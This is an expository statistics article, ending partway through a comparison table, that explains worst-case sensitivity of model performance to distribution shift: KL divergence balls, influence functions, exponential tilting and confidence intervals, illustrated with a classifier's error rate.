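# Worst-case local sensitivity to distribution shift and confidence intervals for model performance

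## Performance as a function of the data distribution

Worst-case local sensitivity measures how quickly an average can deteriorate as the distribution it is taken over begins to change. The average usually measures the performance of a model or system, such as a classifier's error rate, a forecasting model's mean squared error, or the mean waiting time in a simulated queue. Its value depends on the distribution, and small changes of the same size can do anything from no harm to a lot. Worst-case local sensitivity is the rate of deterioration under the most harmful change of that size.

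The same calculation also yields confidence intervals. A finite sample gives an analyst a distribution that differs slightly from the true one. If the permitted change matches the typical size of that difference, the lowest and highest averages over the permitted distributions form an interval for the true performance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, treat both uses as one stream of research. It grew out of robust statistics, stochastic simulation, finance and robust optimization, where people have long had to act on probability models they did not fully trust. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the term "distributional robustness" to the statistician Peter Huber in 1981, and planning against the worst plausible distribution to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor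 who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

### Cases, losses and the plug-in estimate

Write $X$ for a single case, say an image with its correct label. A loss function $h$ gives each case a number, high when the model does badly. The cases come from a data-generating distribution $P_0$, and performance is the average loss under it:

$$\mu = E_{P_0}[h(X)].$$

It is natural to think of $\mu$ as a property of the model. Here it helps to hold the model fixed and treat the distribution as the input: feed in $P_0$ and out comes $\mu$, feed in some other distribution $Q$ and out comes $E_Q[h(X)]$. Fisher and Kennedy (2018), in *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions*, use the standard word "functional" for a rule of this kind, whose input is a whole distribution. (Training goes the other way round: the distribution stays put and the model moves.)

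The analyst observes only $n$ cases, not $P_0$ itself. The obvious substitute for $P_0$ is the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each case. Applying the same formula to $\hat P_n$ gives the plug-in estimate $\hat\mu$, which for an average loss is the sample mean. Plugging in works well for averages, but as Fisher and Kennedy point out, it is unreliable for the density of a continuous variable at a value that has not yet appeared in the data.

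We will use one example throughout. A classifier gets 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the mean loss $\mu$ is the error rate, which we estimate as 10%. The standard deviation of the loss is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.3 when $\mu$ is 10%.

$P_0$ is only meaningful if the test cases came from some population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit for tests of language models. It treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions, and the average over that population as the quantity to estimate. This is a bit of a stretch for a benchmark that a few experts wrote by hand, but an error bar requires some such population because it expresses uncertainty about the population average.

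### The ordinary interval

A different 1,000 cases would have produced a somewhat different number of errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the sample mean across such repeated samples, and for independent cases it equals $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. By the central limit theorem the sample mean is approximately normal around $\mu$ when $n$ is large, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time. That gives the ordinary 95% interval,

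$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

with the sample's own standard deviation in place of the unknown $\sigma$. In the running example the standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.0095$, and the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many analysts each drew 1,000 fresh cases from $P_0$ and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate. This fraction is called the coverage. It does not mean that the true error rate has a 95% probability of lying between 8.1% and 11.9%, although people often read intervals that way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that a Bayesian credible interval does give such a probability, but also requires a prior distribution for the error rate.

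Even the procedure's 95% coverage is only approximate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that at $n = 100$ the nominal 95% interval covered the truth 92.5% of the time. In the extreme case, a model with no errors in 20 cases has an estimated $\sigma$ of zero, so its interval has zero width, although 20 cases cannot show that its error rate is exactly zero. The problem is small with 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The Wilson score interval, an alternative for proportions that did well in the same simulations, is 8.3% to 12.0% for those data.

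Dependence between cases can cause far larger errors in the interval. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss several of them. Miller computed the standard error for one such test, DROP, with a formula that allows for correlation within a passage, and got 1.34 points where the naive formula gave 0.44. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the running example are really ten scans from each of 100 patients, and the classifier gets a patient's scans all right or all wrong. Then there are only 100 independent observations, the standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{100} = 0.03$, and the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%. The formulas below assume independent cases.

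Ignoring sampling error altogether is still common, and it matters for rankings. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for these calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Reweighting, KL divergence and the ball

To define which distributions are "near" $P_0$, we need to describe a change in distribution and measure its size. The simplest change is a reweighting, which makes some cases more probable and others less, but makes no impossible case possible. If $Q$ is the new distribution, the likelihood ratio $L(x) = dQ/dP_0$ gives the change for each case, so $L = 1.2$ means a case is 20% more probable under $Q$ than under $P_0$. Because probabilities still sum to one, $L$ averages to 1 under $P_0$. Performance under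 $Q$ is then an average under $P_0$ weighted by $L$, $E_Q[h] = E_{P_0}[L\,h]$.

Suppose the classifier stays the same but hard cases become more common, so its true error rate rises from 10% to 12%. If the change reweights all errors equally and all correct answers equally, then $L = 0.12/0.10 = 1.2$ on the errors and $L = 0.88/0.90 \approx 0.978$ on the correct answers.

KL divergence condenses all these ratios into one number, the average of $\log L$ under $Q$:

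$$D(Q\,\|\,P_0) = E_Q[\log L] = E_{P_0}[L \log L].$$

With two outcomes the sum has two terms. For the move to 12% it is $0.12\log 1.2 + 0.88\log 0.978 \approx 0.0219 - 0.0198 = 0.0021$. The number means little by itself, so it helps to see a few side by side:

| Error rate under $Q$ | KL divergence from a 10% error rate |
|---|---|
| 11% | 0.0005 |
| 12% | 0.0021 |
| 15% | 0.0122 |
| 20% | 0.0444 |

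Doubling a shift from one percentage point to two multiplies the divergence by almost four. The largest shift possible within a small divergence limit is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of that limit, which is the source of the square-root expansion in the next section. Swapping $Q$ and $P_0$ changes the KL divergence (to 0.0020 for the 12% case), so it is not quite a distance, but the difference hardly matters for small shifts.

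A divergence ball of radius $\eta$ is the set of all $Q$ with $D(Q\,\|\,P_0) \le \eta$. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) defines the worst case as the highest average loss that any distribution in the ball attains, then lets $\eta$ shrink to zero. In the running example, error rates within a ball of radius 0.0021 range from about 8.1% to 12%. The resemblance between this range and the ordinary confidence interval is not a coincidence, and empirical likelihood, which builds intervals by reweighting the observed cases, depends on it.

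KL divergence is one of the phi-divergences, which take the form $E_{P_0}[\phi(L)]$ for a convex function $\phi$; KL uses $\phi(t) = t\log t$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole family in terms of an adversary who may change the relative importance of the cases, but only within a budget.

The adversary can only reweight cases that $P_0$ allows, because KL divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to something $P_0$ rules out. If $P_0$ contains no night-time photographs, neither does any distribution in a ball around it, however large the radius. Around the empirical distribution, the adversary is limited to the $n$ cases the analyst collected. Namkoong and colleagues, whose own stability measure has the same restriction, think this matters little in practice because they follow the distribution of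 the loss, not of the raw cases. Their argument has some merit, since a night-time photograph that the classifier gets wrong has a loss of 1, which was already possible, so adding such photographs only reweights the losses. But the argument doesn't establish how large a radius would have been enough to include them.

### The influence function

Unlike a ball, which covers every direction of change at once, the influence function is defined for a single direction. Mixing a small share $\epsilon$ of another distribution $Q$ into $P_0$ gives $(1-\epsilon)P_0 + \epsilon Q$, and performance changes at some rate as $\epsilon$ increases from zero. When $Q$ puts all its weight on one case $x$, that rate is the influence function at $x$. The idea is due to Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, which treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator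 viewed as a functional.

Raising only the probability of $x$ would make the total exceed one. As Fisher and Kennedy explain, extra probability at one point has to come from somewhere else, so an ordinary partial derivative is not well defined. Mixing avoids this problem by taking the extra probability proportionally from everything in $P_0$.

For a plain average the derivation takes one line. The average loss under the mixture is $(1-\epsilon)\mu + \epsilon h(x)$. Subtract $\mu$, divide by $\epsilon$, and what remains is

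$$IF(x) = h(x) - \mu.$$

In the running example, the influence of an error is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and that of a correct answer is $-0.1$. Mixing in 1% of extra errors should therefore raise the error rate by 0.9 percentage points, which matches the direct calculation $0.99 \times 10\% + 1\% = 10.9\%$.

The influence function averages to zero under $P_0$, and for a plain average its variance is $\sigma^2$. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (Zepeda-Tello, Schomaker and colleagues, 2022) shows that dividing the variance of the influence function by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error, which determines the width of the ordinary confidence interval. For a plain average this is the familiar $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the method is mainly useful for performance measures that are not plain averages.

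Precision is one of these, since it is the frequency of a classifier's genuine alarms divided by the frequency of all its alarms. For precision, the tutorial's formula for a ratio of two means simplifies to $(A - rB)/b$, where $r$ is the precision, $b$ is the frequency of alarms, $A$ is 1 for a genuine alarm and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is 1 for any alarm and 0 otherwise. If 10% of cases set off an alarm and 80% of alarms are genuine, a genuine alarm has influence $+2$, a false alarm has influence $-8$, and a case with no alarm has influence 0. For a ratio, these influences give only the initial slope of the curve, whereas for a plain average the straight line is exact at every $\epsilon$.

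### Sampling error and distribution shift

That exactness has a useful consequence. For any distribution $Q$,

$$E_Q[h] - \mu = E_Q[h - \mu],$$

so the gap in performance between $Q$ and $P_0$ is the average influence under $Q$. Put the empirical distribution in for $Q$, and the left-hand side is the error of the estimate. Put in the distribution that the classifier will meet next year, and the left-hand side is the change in its performance. The mathematics is the same, but it answers two different questions: how far the estimate may be from the truth because the sample is finite, and how far performance would move if the distribution itself changed.

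Blanchet and colleagues distinguish sampling error from distribution shift when they list what can go wrong between collecting data and acting on it. They also distinguish both from contamination, in which the data were already faulty when they arrived (mislabelled test cases, for instance). Contamination calls for correcting the data, whereas sampling error and shift call for guarding against what comes later. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, describe the same chain from $P_0$ to the sample to the test distribution. They assume a sample large enough to make sampling error negligible, so that they can study contamination and shift without it.

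Their assumption is reasonable because sampling error shrinks with more data. With 100,000 test cases and the same 10% error rate, the ordinary interval narrows to between 9.8% and 10.2%. Collecting more data from the same distribution does not reduce the effect of shift in this way. Namkoong and colleagues took the position of an analyst in 2015 and trained two classifiers, a gradient-boosted tree model and a random forest, to predict whether a person uses healthcare services. The two were almost equally accurate on fresh data from 2015, but their performance diverged sharply in the following years. A narrower interval around the 2015 figures would not have predicted this, because those figures estimated accuracy only in 2015.

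How the radius $\eta$ is set depends on what the ball represents. If it represents sampling error, statistical theory gives the radius, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If it represents a shift at deployment, a single test sample can't determine the radius, so the analyst has to set it using data from other years or sites, or a judgement about where the model will be used.

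## The largest change in average loss under a small reweighting of the data

The worst-case problem is to find the highest average loss in a KL ball of radius $\eta$ around $P_0$:

$$\max_Q\; E_Q[h]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(Q\,\|\,P_0)\le\eta.$$

For an error rate this takes no ingenuity. There are only two possible losses, so the worst $Q$ makes errors more common until the divergence reaches $\eta$. When the loss takes many values, it is less obvious where the extra probability should go. Putting it all on the single worst case raises the average most per unit of probability moved, but concentrating probability like that uses up the divergence quickly. Spreading it over all the above-average cases is cheaper and also achieves less. For small $\eta$ the best compromise has a simple value:

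$$\max_Q E_Q[h]\;\approx\;\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}.$$

In the running example, with $\mu = 10\%$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, reweighting the data within a radius of 0.005 can raise the error rate to about $10\% + 0.3\times 0.1 = 13\%$.

A divergence of 0.005 is small. Lam gives the example of a queue with exponentially distributed service times, where a divergence of this size corresponds to servers working roughly 10% faster or slower. For a normal distribution, it corresponds to shifting the distribution by a tenth of its standard deviation, which would be hard to see in a histogram.

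### A short argument

Write the likelihood ratio as $L = 1+\delta$, where $\delta(x)$ is the proportional change in the probability of case $x$. Since $L$ averages to 1 under $P_0$, $\delta$ averages to 0. For small $\delta$, $(1+\delta)\log(1+\delta)\approx\delta+\delta^2/2$, and averaging removes the first term:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_0)\approx\tfrac12\,E_{P_0}[\delta^2].$$

A ball of radius $\eta$ therefore allows perturbations with a mean square of about $2\eta$. The change in average loss is $E_{P_0}[\delta h]$, which equals $E_{P_0}[\delta(h-\mu)]$ because $\delta$ averages to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

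$$E_Q[h]-\mu=E_{P_0}[\delta(h-\mu)]\le\sigma\sqrt{E_{P_0}[\delta^2]}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}.$$

The two sides are equal when $\delta$ is proportional to $h-\mu$, the influence function. The worst reweighting therefore changes each case's probability in proportion to how far its loss is from the average, raising it for losses above the average and lowering it for losses below. At $\eta = 0.005$ in the running example, errors become 30% more probable and correct answers 3.3% less probable.

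The square root appears because the average loss changes in proportion to $\delta$ while the divergence changes in proportion to $\delta^2$. The loss therefore rises fastest per unit of divergence near $P_0$. In the running example, the first 0.005 of divergence adds 3 percentage points to the error rate, and the next 0.005 adds only about 1.2. The change in loss per unit of divergence goes to infinity as the radius shrinks, so it is useless as a measure of sensitivity. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) instead divides the change in loss by $\sqrt\eta$, which for KL divergence gives $\sqrt2\,\sigma$.

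The standard deviation appears because reweighting can change the average loss only if the loss differs between cases. Suppose a forecasting model has the same average loss as the classifier, 0.1, but the standard deviation of its loss on individual cases is only 0.05. At a radius of 0.005, the classifier's average loss can rise by 0.03 and the forecasting model's by 0.005. Variation between cases doesn't matter if it doesn't affect the loss. For example, photographs may differ greatly in lighting, but if the classifier does equally well in every light, changing the mix of lighting doesn't change its average loss.

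*Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about a decision whose cost depends on a parameter known only through a posterior distribution. Sensitivity to errors in that posterior is the standard deviation of the expected cost across parameter values. This sensitivity can be small even when the parameter is very uncertain, provided the expected cost barely depends on the parameter.

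The argument's only approximation is replacing KL divergence with half the mean square of $\delta$. That mean square is the chi-square divergence, which is also a phi-divergence. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2015), in *Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics*, note that Cauchy–Schwarz gives a bound in terms of it directly. For KL divergence, the replacement is safe only if $\delta$ is small for every case. Suppose $Q$ raises the probability of a one-in-a-million case to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is about 0.006, but half the mean square of $\delta$ is about 0.5. A KL ball therefore contains some distributions that the short argument misses, and if the rare case has a very large loss, one of them may produce the largest change in average loss.

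### The exponentially tilted worst case

Lam's full derivation avoids this approximation. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the problem is to maximise $E_{P_0}[hL]$ over non-negative $L$ that average to 1 and satisfy $E_{P_0}[L\log L]\le\eta$. The objective is linear in $L$ and the constraint is convex, which is why Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, can solve the same problem through its Lagrangian. The Lagrangian replaces the hard limit with a price $\alpha$ for each unit of divergence:

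$$E_{P_0}[hL]-\alpha\left(E_{P_0}[L\log L]-\eta\right).$$

Now take the cases one at a time. A small increase in $L(x)$ gains $h(x)$ and costs $\alpha(\log L(x)+1)$. At the optimum, gain minus cost must be the same for every case, because otherwise moving a little probability from one case to another would improve the total. So $\log L(x)$ equals $h(x)/\alpha$ plus a constant, and the requirement that $L$ average to 1 fixes the constant. With $\beta = 1/\alpha$,

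$$L^*(x)=\frac{e^{\beta h(x)}}{E_{P_0}[e^{\beta h}]}.$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Each extra unit of loss multiplies a case's relative probability by $e^\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, $L^*$ is close to $1+\beta(h-\mu)$, the linear reweighting from the short argument.

It remains to choose $\beta$ so that the tilted distribution lies exactly on the edge of the ball. Define $\psi(\beta)=\log E_{P_0}[e^{\beta h}]$, the logarithm of the loss's moment generating function. Its derivative $\psi'(\beta)$ is the average loss under the tilted distribution, and substituting $L^*$ into the definition of KL divergence gives $\beta\psi'(\beta)-\psi(\beta)$. The tilt $\beta^*$ therefore solves

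$$\beta\psi'(\beta)-\psi(\beta)=\eta,$$

and the worst-case average loss is $\psi'(\beta^*)$. The left-hand side is zero at $\beta=0$ and has slope $\beta\psi''(\beta)$, where $\psi''(\beta)$ is the variance of the loss under the tilted distribution. Unless the loss is constant, that slope is positive for every positive $\beta$, so for small $\eta$ the equation has exactly one positive solution.

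In the running example, $\psi(\beta)=\log(0.9+0.1e^\beta)$. At $\eta=0.005$ the solution is $\beta^*\approx0.308$, which raises the odds of an error by 36% and gives an error rate of 13.13%.

An identity from Dupuis and colleagues' proof confirms that no other distribution in the ball does worse. Write $Q_\beta$ for the distribution with tilt $\beta$. Then for any $Q$ with finite divergence from $P_0$,

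$$\beta E_Q[h]-D(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\psi(\beta)-D(Q\,\|\,Q_\beta).$$

The last divergence cannot be negative. Dropping it and using $D(Q\,\|\,P_0)\le\eta$ leaves an upper bound that holds throughout the ball, for any positive $\beta$:

$$E_Q[h]\le\frac{\psi(\beta)+\eta}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=\beta^*$ the right-hand side equals $\psi'(\beta^*)$, and the tilted distribution attains it. Other values of $\beta$ give looser upper bounds that are still valid, so a rough guess at the tilt is enough to get one. In the running example, guessing $\beta = 1/3$ gives 13.14%. The first-order formula is not guaranteed to give an upper bound, and its value here, 13.0%, is slightly too low.

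### The expansion and its skewness term

The simple formula comes from expanding these equations around $\beta=0$. The coefficients of $\psi$ are the cumulants of the loss. The first is the mean $\mu$, the second is the variance $\sigma^2$, and the third, $\kappa_3=E_{P_0}[(h-\mu)^3]$, measures skewness. The average loss and the divergence under a small tilt are

$$\psi'(\beta)=\mu+\sigma^2\beta+\tfrac12\kappa_3\beta^2+\cdots$$

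$$\beta\psi'(\beta)-\psi(\beta)=\tfrac12\sigma^2\beta^2+\tfrac13\kappa_3\beta^3+\cdots$$

Setting the second line equal to $\eta$ and solving for the tilt gives

$$\beta^*=\frac{\sqrt{2\eta}}{\sigma}-\frac{2\kappa_3}{3\sigma^4}\,\eta+\cdots$$

Putting this back into the first line, two skewness terms appear at order $\eta$. One, with coefficient $-2/3$, comes from the correction to the tilt, and the other, with coefficient $+1$, comes from the curvature of $\psi'$. They add up to Lam's expansion:

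$$\max_Q E_Q[h]=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\sigma^2}\,\eta+O(\eta^{3/2}).$$

For an error rate $\mu$, the third cumulant is $\mu(1-\mu)(1-2\mu)$, which is 0.072 when $\mu$ is 10%. The skewness term at $\eta=0.005$ is then 0.13 percentage points. The second-order approximation is 13.13%, which matches the exact answer to two decimal places.

Skewness matters because the reweighting changes the spread of the losses as well as their average. If most losses are low and a few are high, shifting probability towards the high ones increases the variance, so further tilting raises the average loss faster. The effect is larger for rarer errors. At the same radius, the worst-case error rate for a classifier with a 1% error rate is 2.0% to first order, 2.16% with the skewness term, and 2.15% exactly. The error rate more than doubles, although it rises by fewer percentage points than the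 10% classifier's.

The best case requires no new derivation. Lam replaces $h$ with $-h$, which turns the maximum into a minimum and makes the tilt negative. The standard deviation is the same for $-h$ as for $h$, so the first-order term changes sign. The third cumulant changes sign twice, once when $h$ becomes $-h$ and once when the result is turned back into a minimum, so the skewness term keeps its sign:

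$$\min_Q E_Q[h]=\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\sigma^2}\,\eta+O(\eta^{3/2}).$$

Positive skewness therefore moves both ends of the range up. In the running example, the error rate can fall to 7.14% or rise to 13.13%, so the range extends slightly further above 10% than below it.

### How large a radius the approximation tolerates

The approximation is local, and it does eventually break down. For the 10% classifier, the worst-case error rates are:

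| Radius $\eta$ | First order | Second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 10.95% | 10.96% | 10.96% |
| 0.005 | 13.00% | 13.13% | 13.13% |
| 0.05 | 19.5% | 20.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 53.3% | 49.5% |

At a radius of 0.5, the first-order formula is more than nine percentage points too low, and adding the skewness term makes the estimate almost four points too high. At a radius of 1.5, the second-order formula gives an error rate of 102%. The true worst case reaches 100% at a radius of $\log 10\approx2.30$ and stays there.

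The first-order formula fails at a much smaller radius for the best case than for the worst case, because the 10% error rate is closer to 0% than to 100%. A distribution with no errors has a divergence of only 0.105 from $P_0$, so the best case is exactly zero at any larger radius. The formula already gives a negative error rate at a radius of 0.06.

How quickly the approximation fails as the radius grows depends on the shape of the loss distribution. For a linear loss and a normal $P_0$, the approximation is exact. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst case is then $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\eta}$ at every radius, a result they credit to Hu and Hong. The worst distribution is normal with the same covariance as $P_0$ but a different mean. The higher-order terms in the expansion vanish because a normal variable's cumulants beyond the variance are all zero.

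### Constant losses and heavy tails

Lam's theorem assumes that the loss $h$ is not constant under $P_0$ and that $E_{P_0}[e^{\beta h}]$ is finite for $\beta$ in some interval around zero.

If every case has the same loss, every reweighting has the same average, so the worst case equals $\mu$ at any radius and the sensitivity is zero. This is sensible when the loss really is constant, but it can mislead when the loss is constant only in a small sample. The model with no errors in 20 cases has zero sensitivity because all 20 losses are equal, which is also why its ordinary interval had zero width.

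The second assumption excludes heavy tails. Hu and Hong prove that the KL worst case is finite only if the loss has a light right tail, meaning that $E_{P_0}[e^{\beta h}]$ is finite for some positive $\beta$. If the right tail is heavier than this, the worst case is infinite, however small the radius.

Suppose, for example, that the loss is a repair bill, in units where the smallest possible bill is 1, and the probability that a bill exceeds $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so at $\eta=0.005$ the first-order formula predicts that the mean will increase by about 0.09. Now mix into $P_0$ a small share $\epsilon$ of bills drawn only from those above $t$. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence of the mixture from $P_0$ is at most $\epsilon\log(t^3)=3\epsilon\log t$. For $t$ equal to one million, a share of 0.00012 stays within the limit of 0.005. Bills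 above one million average 1.5 million, so the mean rises by about 180. Raising $t$ further can make the increase arbitrarily large, because $t$ grows much faster than its logarithm.

An exponentially decaying tail is the boundary between a finite and an infinite worst case. With such a tail, the divergence needed to move a fixed amount of weight onto bills above $t$ grows in proportion to $t$, and so does the resulting increase in the average bill. Error rates and other bounded losses always have a finite worst case. Squared errors have one if the errors are normal, but not if large errors are as common as in the repair example. Hu and Hong regard this sensitivity to heavy tails as a limitation of KL divergence, particularly in financial risk management, where such tails are common. Other divergences penalize extreme reweighting more heavily and can give a finite worst case.

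### Robust Monte Carlo

Before Lam, Glasserman and Xu (2014) applied the tilted worst case to financial risk management, where an analyst has a baseline model of prices and wants to know how wrong a risk estimate could be if that model is somewhat mistaken. Xu (2013), in *Financial Portfolio Risk Management*, sets out the same approach in detail. Xu treats the divergence as the amount of extra information needed to make an alternative model preferable to the baseline, so the radius limits how implausible an alternative may be.

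In their method, robust Monte Carlo, the analyst simulates the baseline model once, records the loss for each draw, and picks a value of $\beta$ instead of solving for $\beta^*$. Weighting each draw by $e^{\beta h}$, divided by the average of $e^{\beta h}$ over all draws, gives estimates of the average loss and the divergence under that tilt. Repeating the calculation for a range of positive and negative $\beta$ gives the worst and best cases over a range of radii, without any new simulation. The weighted draws also estimate the worst-case distribution as well as its average loss.

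The method works equally well on test data. With 1,000 cases and $\beta=0.308$, the weight on each of the 100 errors rises from 0.001 to about 0.00131, and the weight on each correct answer falls to about 0.00097. The weighted error rate is 13.13%, as before.

For a single average, this exact curve takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to use the expansion instead. The expansion's advantage is its explicit coefficient, which shows which feature of the loss matters. A modified form of the coefficient also applies to systems whose output depends on many random draws, where the exact problem is much harder.

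In a simulation, the average of $e^{\beta h}$ over the draws is always finite, even if the true expectation is infinite, because any finite set of draws has a largest loss. With the repair bills above, the analyst would get a reasonable-looking worst case, but a longer simulation would give a different one, probably larger. Xu handles heavy tails by switching to another measure, $\alpha$-divergence.

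One of Xu's examples is the variance of a portfolio with normally distributed returns. The worst-case distribution is also normal, with the same mean and a larger variance. The same mathematics applies to a forecasting model whose errors are normal with mean zero and variance $s^2$, since its mean squared error is $s^2$. Tilting by squared error gives a normal distribution with variance $s^2/(1-2\beta s^2)$. The standard deviation of the squared error is $\sqrt2\,s^2$, so at $\eta=0.005$ the first-order formula gives a 14.1% increase in mean squared error. The exact increase is 14.8%.

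### Comparison with changing a model's parameters

The traditional way to test sensitivity is to assume a family of distributions, such as the exponential or the normal, and differentiate the average loss with respect to the family's parameters. The forecasting model shows how much this can miss. An analyst who assumes normal errors with mean zero might try adding a small bias $m$. The mean squared error becomes $s^2+m^2$, whose derivative at $m=0$ is zero, so the model appears to be insensitive. A bias large enough to produce a divergence of 0.005 raises the mean squared error by only 1%, against 14.8% for the worst reweighting of the same size. (Differentiating with respect to the variance would have found the problem, but the analyst has to think of it.)

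Lam proves that a parametric derivative can never exceed the worst-case coefficient when the parameter change is measured by the square root of the KL divergence it causes. This common scale is needed because a parameter's units are arbitrary. For example, a derivative per second is sixty times smaller than the same derivative per minute. The proof uses the fact that a member of the family at divergence $\eta$ from $P_0$ belongs to the ball, so its average loss lies between the best and worst cases. After subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\sqrt\eta$, these two bounds converge to $-\sqrt2\,\sigma$ and $+\sqrt2\,\sigma$ as $\eta$ goes to zero, so the parametric derivative lies between those limits.

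Dupuis and colleagues express the same bound in the parameter's own units. For small changes in a parameter $\theta$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12 I(\theta)(\Delta\theta)^2$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply the distribution changes with the parameter. Substituting this gives

$$\left|\frac{d}{d\theta}E_\theta[h]\right|\le\sigma\sqrt{I(\theta)}.$$

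One factor depends on the loss and the other on the family, so an analyst can bound the effect of many parameters without estimating a separate derivative for each.

The bound is exact, for example, when service times are exponential with rate 1 and the loss is the service time itself. The worst-case tilt then gives another exponential distribution with a lower rate, so the parametric derivative and the worst-case coefficient agree. They differ if the loss instead records whether a service takes more than twice the average time, which happens 13.5% of the time. To first order, a 10% change in the rate moves that probability by 2.7 percentage points, whereas the worst reweighting with the same divergence moves it by 3.4. The extra 0.7 points come from distributions that put more probability beyond the threshold without remaining exponential.

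The worst case is 0.7 points larger over the ball because it contains more distributions, but that isn't evidence that the additional ones are likely to occur. If the analyst has good reason to believe that service times are exponential and doubts only the rate, 2.7 is the better figure, but 3.4 is safer if the exponential was chosen because it made the queue easy to analyse.

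## How the answer depends on which shifts are allowed

The coefficient $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ is specific to the KL ball. An analyst could just as well limit the share of cases that change, or how much more common any one case may become, which would change the coefficient. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) gives a definition that covers all such limits, building on their earlier paper, *Worst-case sensitivity*.

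Take a family of sets of distributions that contains only $P_0$ at radius zero and grows with $\eta$. Let $V(\eta)$ be the highest average loss in the set. Worst-case sensitivity is the right derivative of $V$ at zero ("right" because a radius can't be negative):

$$S=\lim_{\eta\downarrow0}\frac{V(\eta)-\mu}{\eta}.$$

For the KL ball this limit is infinite, as the previous section showed, so the general version divides by a growth rate $g(\eta)$ instead of $\eta$. The choice of $g$ depends on how fast the divergence grows as $P_0$ moves a small distance $t$ in a fixed direction. If the divergence grows like $t^k$, then $g(\eta)=\eta^{1/k}$. KL divergence and the other smooth phi-divergences, such as chi-square, have $k=2$, so $g(\eta)=\sqrt{\eta}$. The remaining reweighting rules below have $k=1$.

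Whatever the rule, $S$ measures the spread of the loss. Adding a constant to every loss does not change $S$, because it adds the same constant to the average under every distribution. Doubling every loss doubles $S$. $S$ is zero only if the loss is constant, because otherwise the adversary can change each case's probability in proportion to $h-\mu$, which always increases the average.

$V$ is concave in $\eta$ under every rule below that makes it start out linearly, except the two-sided cap (the last row of the table). For these concave cases, the line $\mu+S\eta$ lies on or above $V$, so the first-order formula is a valid upper bound at every radius, unlike the square-root formula for KL.

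### Formulas for reweighting

**Smooth phi-divergences.** Suppose $\phi$ is smooth and strictly convex, with $\phi(1)=\phi'(1)=0$. Then the divergence of a small reweighting $L=1+\delta$ is about $\tfrac12\phi''(1)E_{P_0}[\delta^2]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for KL gives

$$S=\sigma\sqrt{2/\phi''(1)}.$$

KL divergence meets the conditions on $\phi$ after replacing $t\log t$ with $t\log t-t+1$, which leaves the divergence unchanged because $L$ has mean 1. All smooth phi-divergences therefore give the same sensitivity up to a constant factor.

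**Total variation.** Here $\phi(t)=|t-1|$, so the radius $\eta$ is twice the probability that moves. The divergence depends only on how much probability moves, so the adversary moves $\eta/2$ from the lowest loss to the highest. The sensitivity is half the range of the loss.

**Capped likelihood ratios.** The likelihood ratio must satisfy $L\le1+\eta$, a constraint Gotoh and colleagues call budgeted uncertainty. The adversary multiplies the probability of every case by $1+\eta$, except for those with the lowest loss, from which it takes the added probability. This raises the average loss by $\eta\,(\mu-\min h)$. The slope depends only on how far the lowest loss is below the average, which is odd for a worst-case measure.

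**Mixtures.** The adversary replaces a share $\eta$ of $P_0$ with cases that have higher loss. If the replacement can be the single worst case, the slope is $\max h-\mu$, the largest value of the influence function. Under a milder rule, the replacement cases come from the worst tail, say the worst fifth of cases, and the slope is the average loss in that tail minus $\mu$. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

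For the 10% classifier, the formulas give:

| Limit on the reweighting | Meaning of the radius $\eta$ | Sensitivity | 10% classifier | $\eta$ at which errors reach 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of $L\log L$ | $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ | 0.42 | 0.0021 |
| Half chi-square | average of $(L-1)^2/2$ | $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ | 0.42 | 0.0022 |
| Total variation | average of $\lvert L-1\rvert$ | $(\max h-\min h)/2$ | 0.50 | 0.04 |
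| Capped ratio | $L\le1+\eta$ | $\mu-\min h$ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
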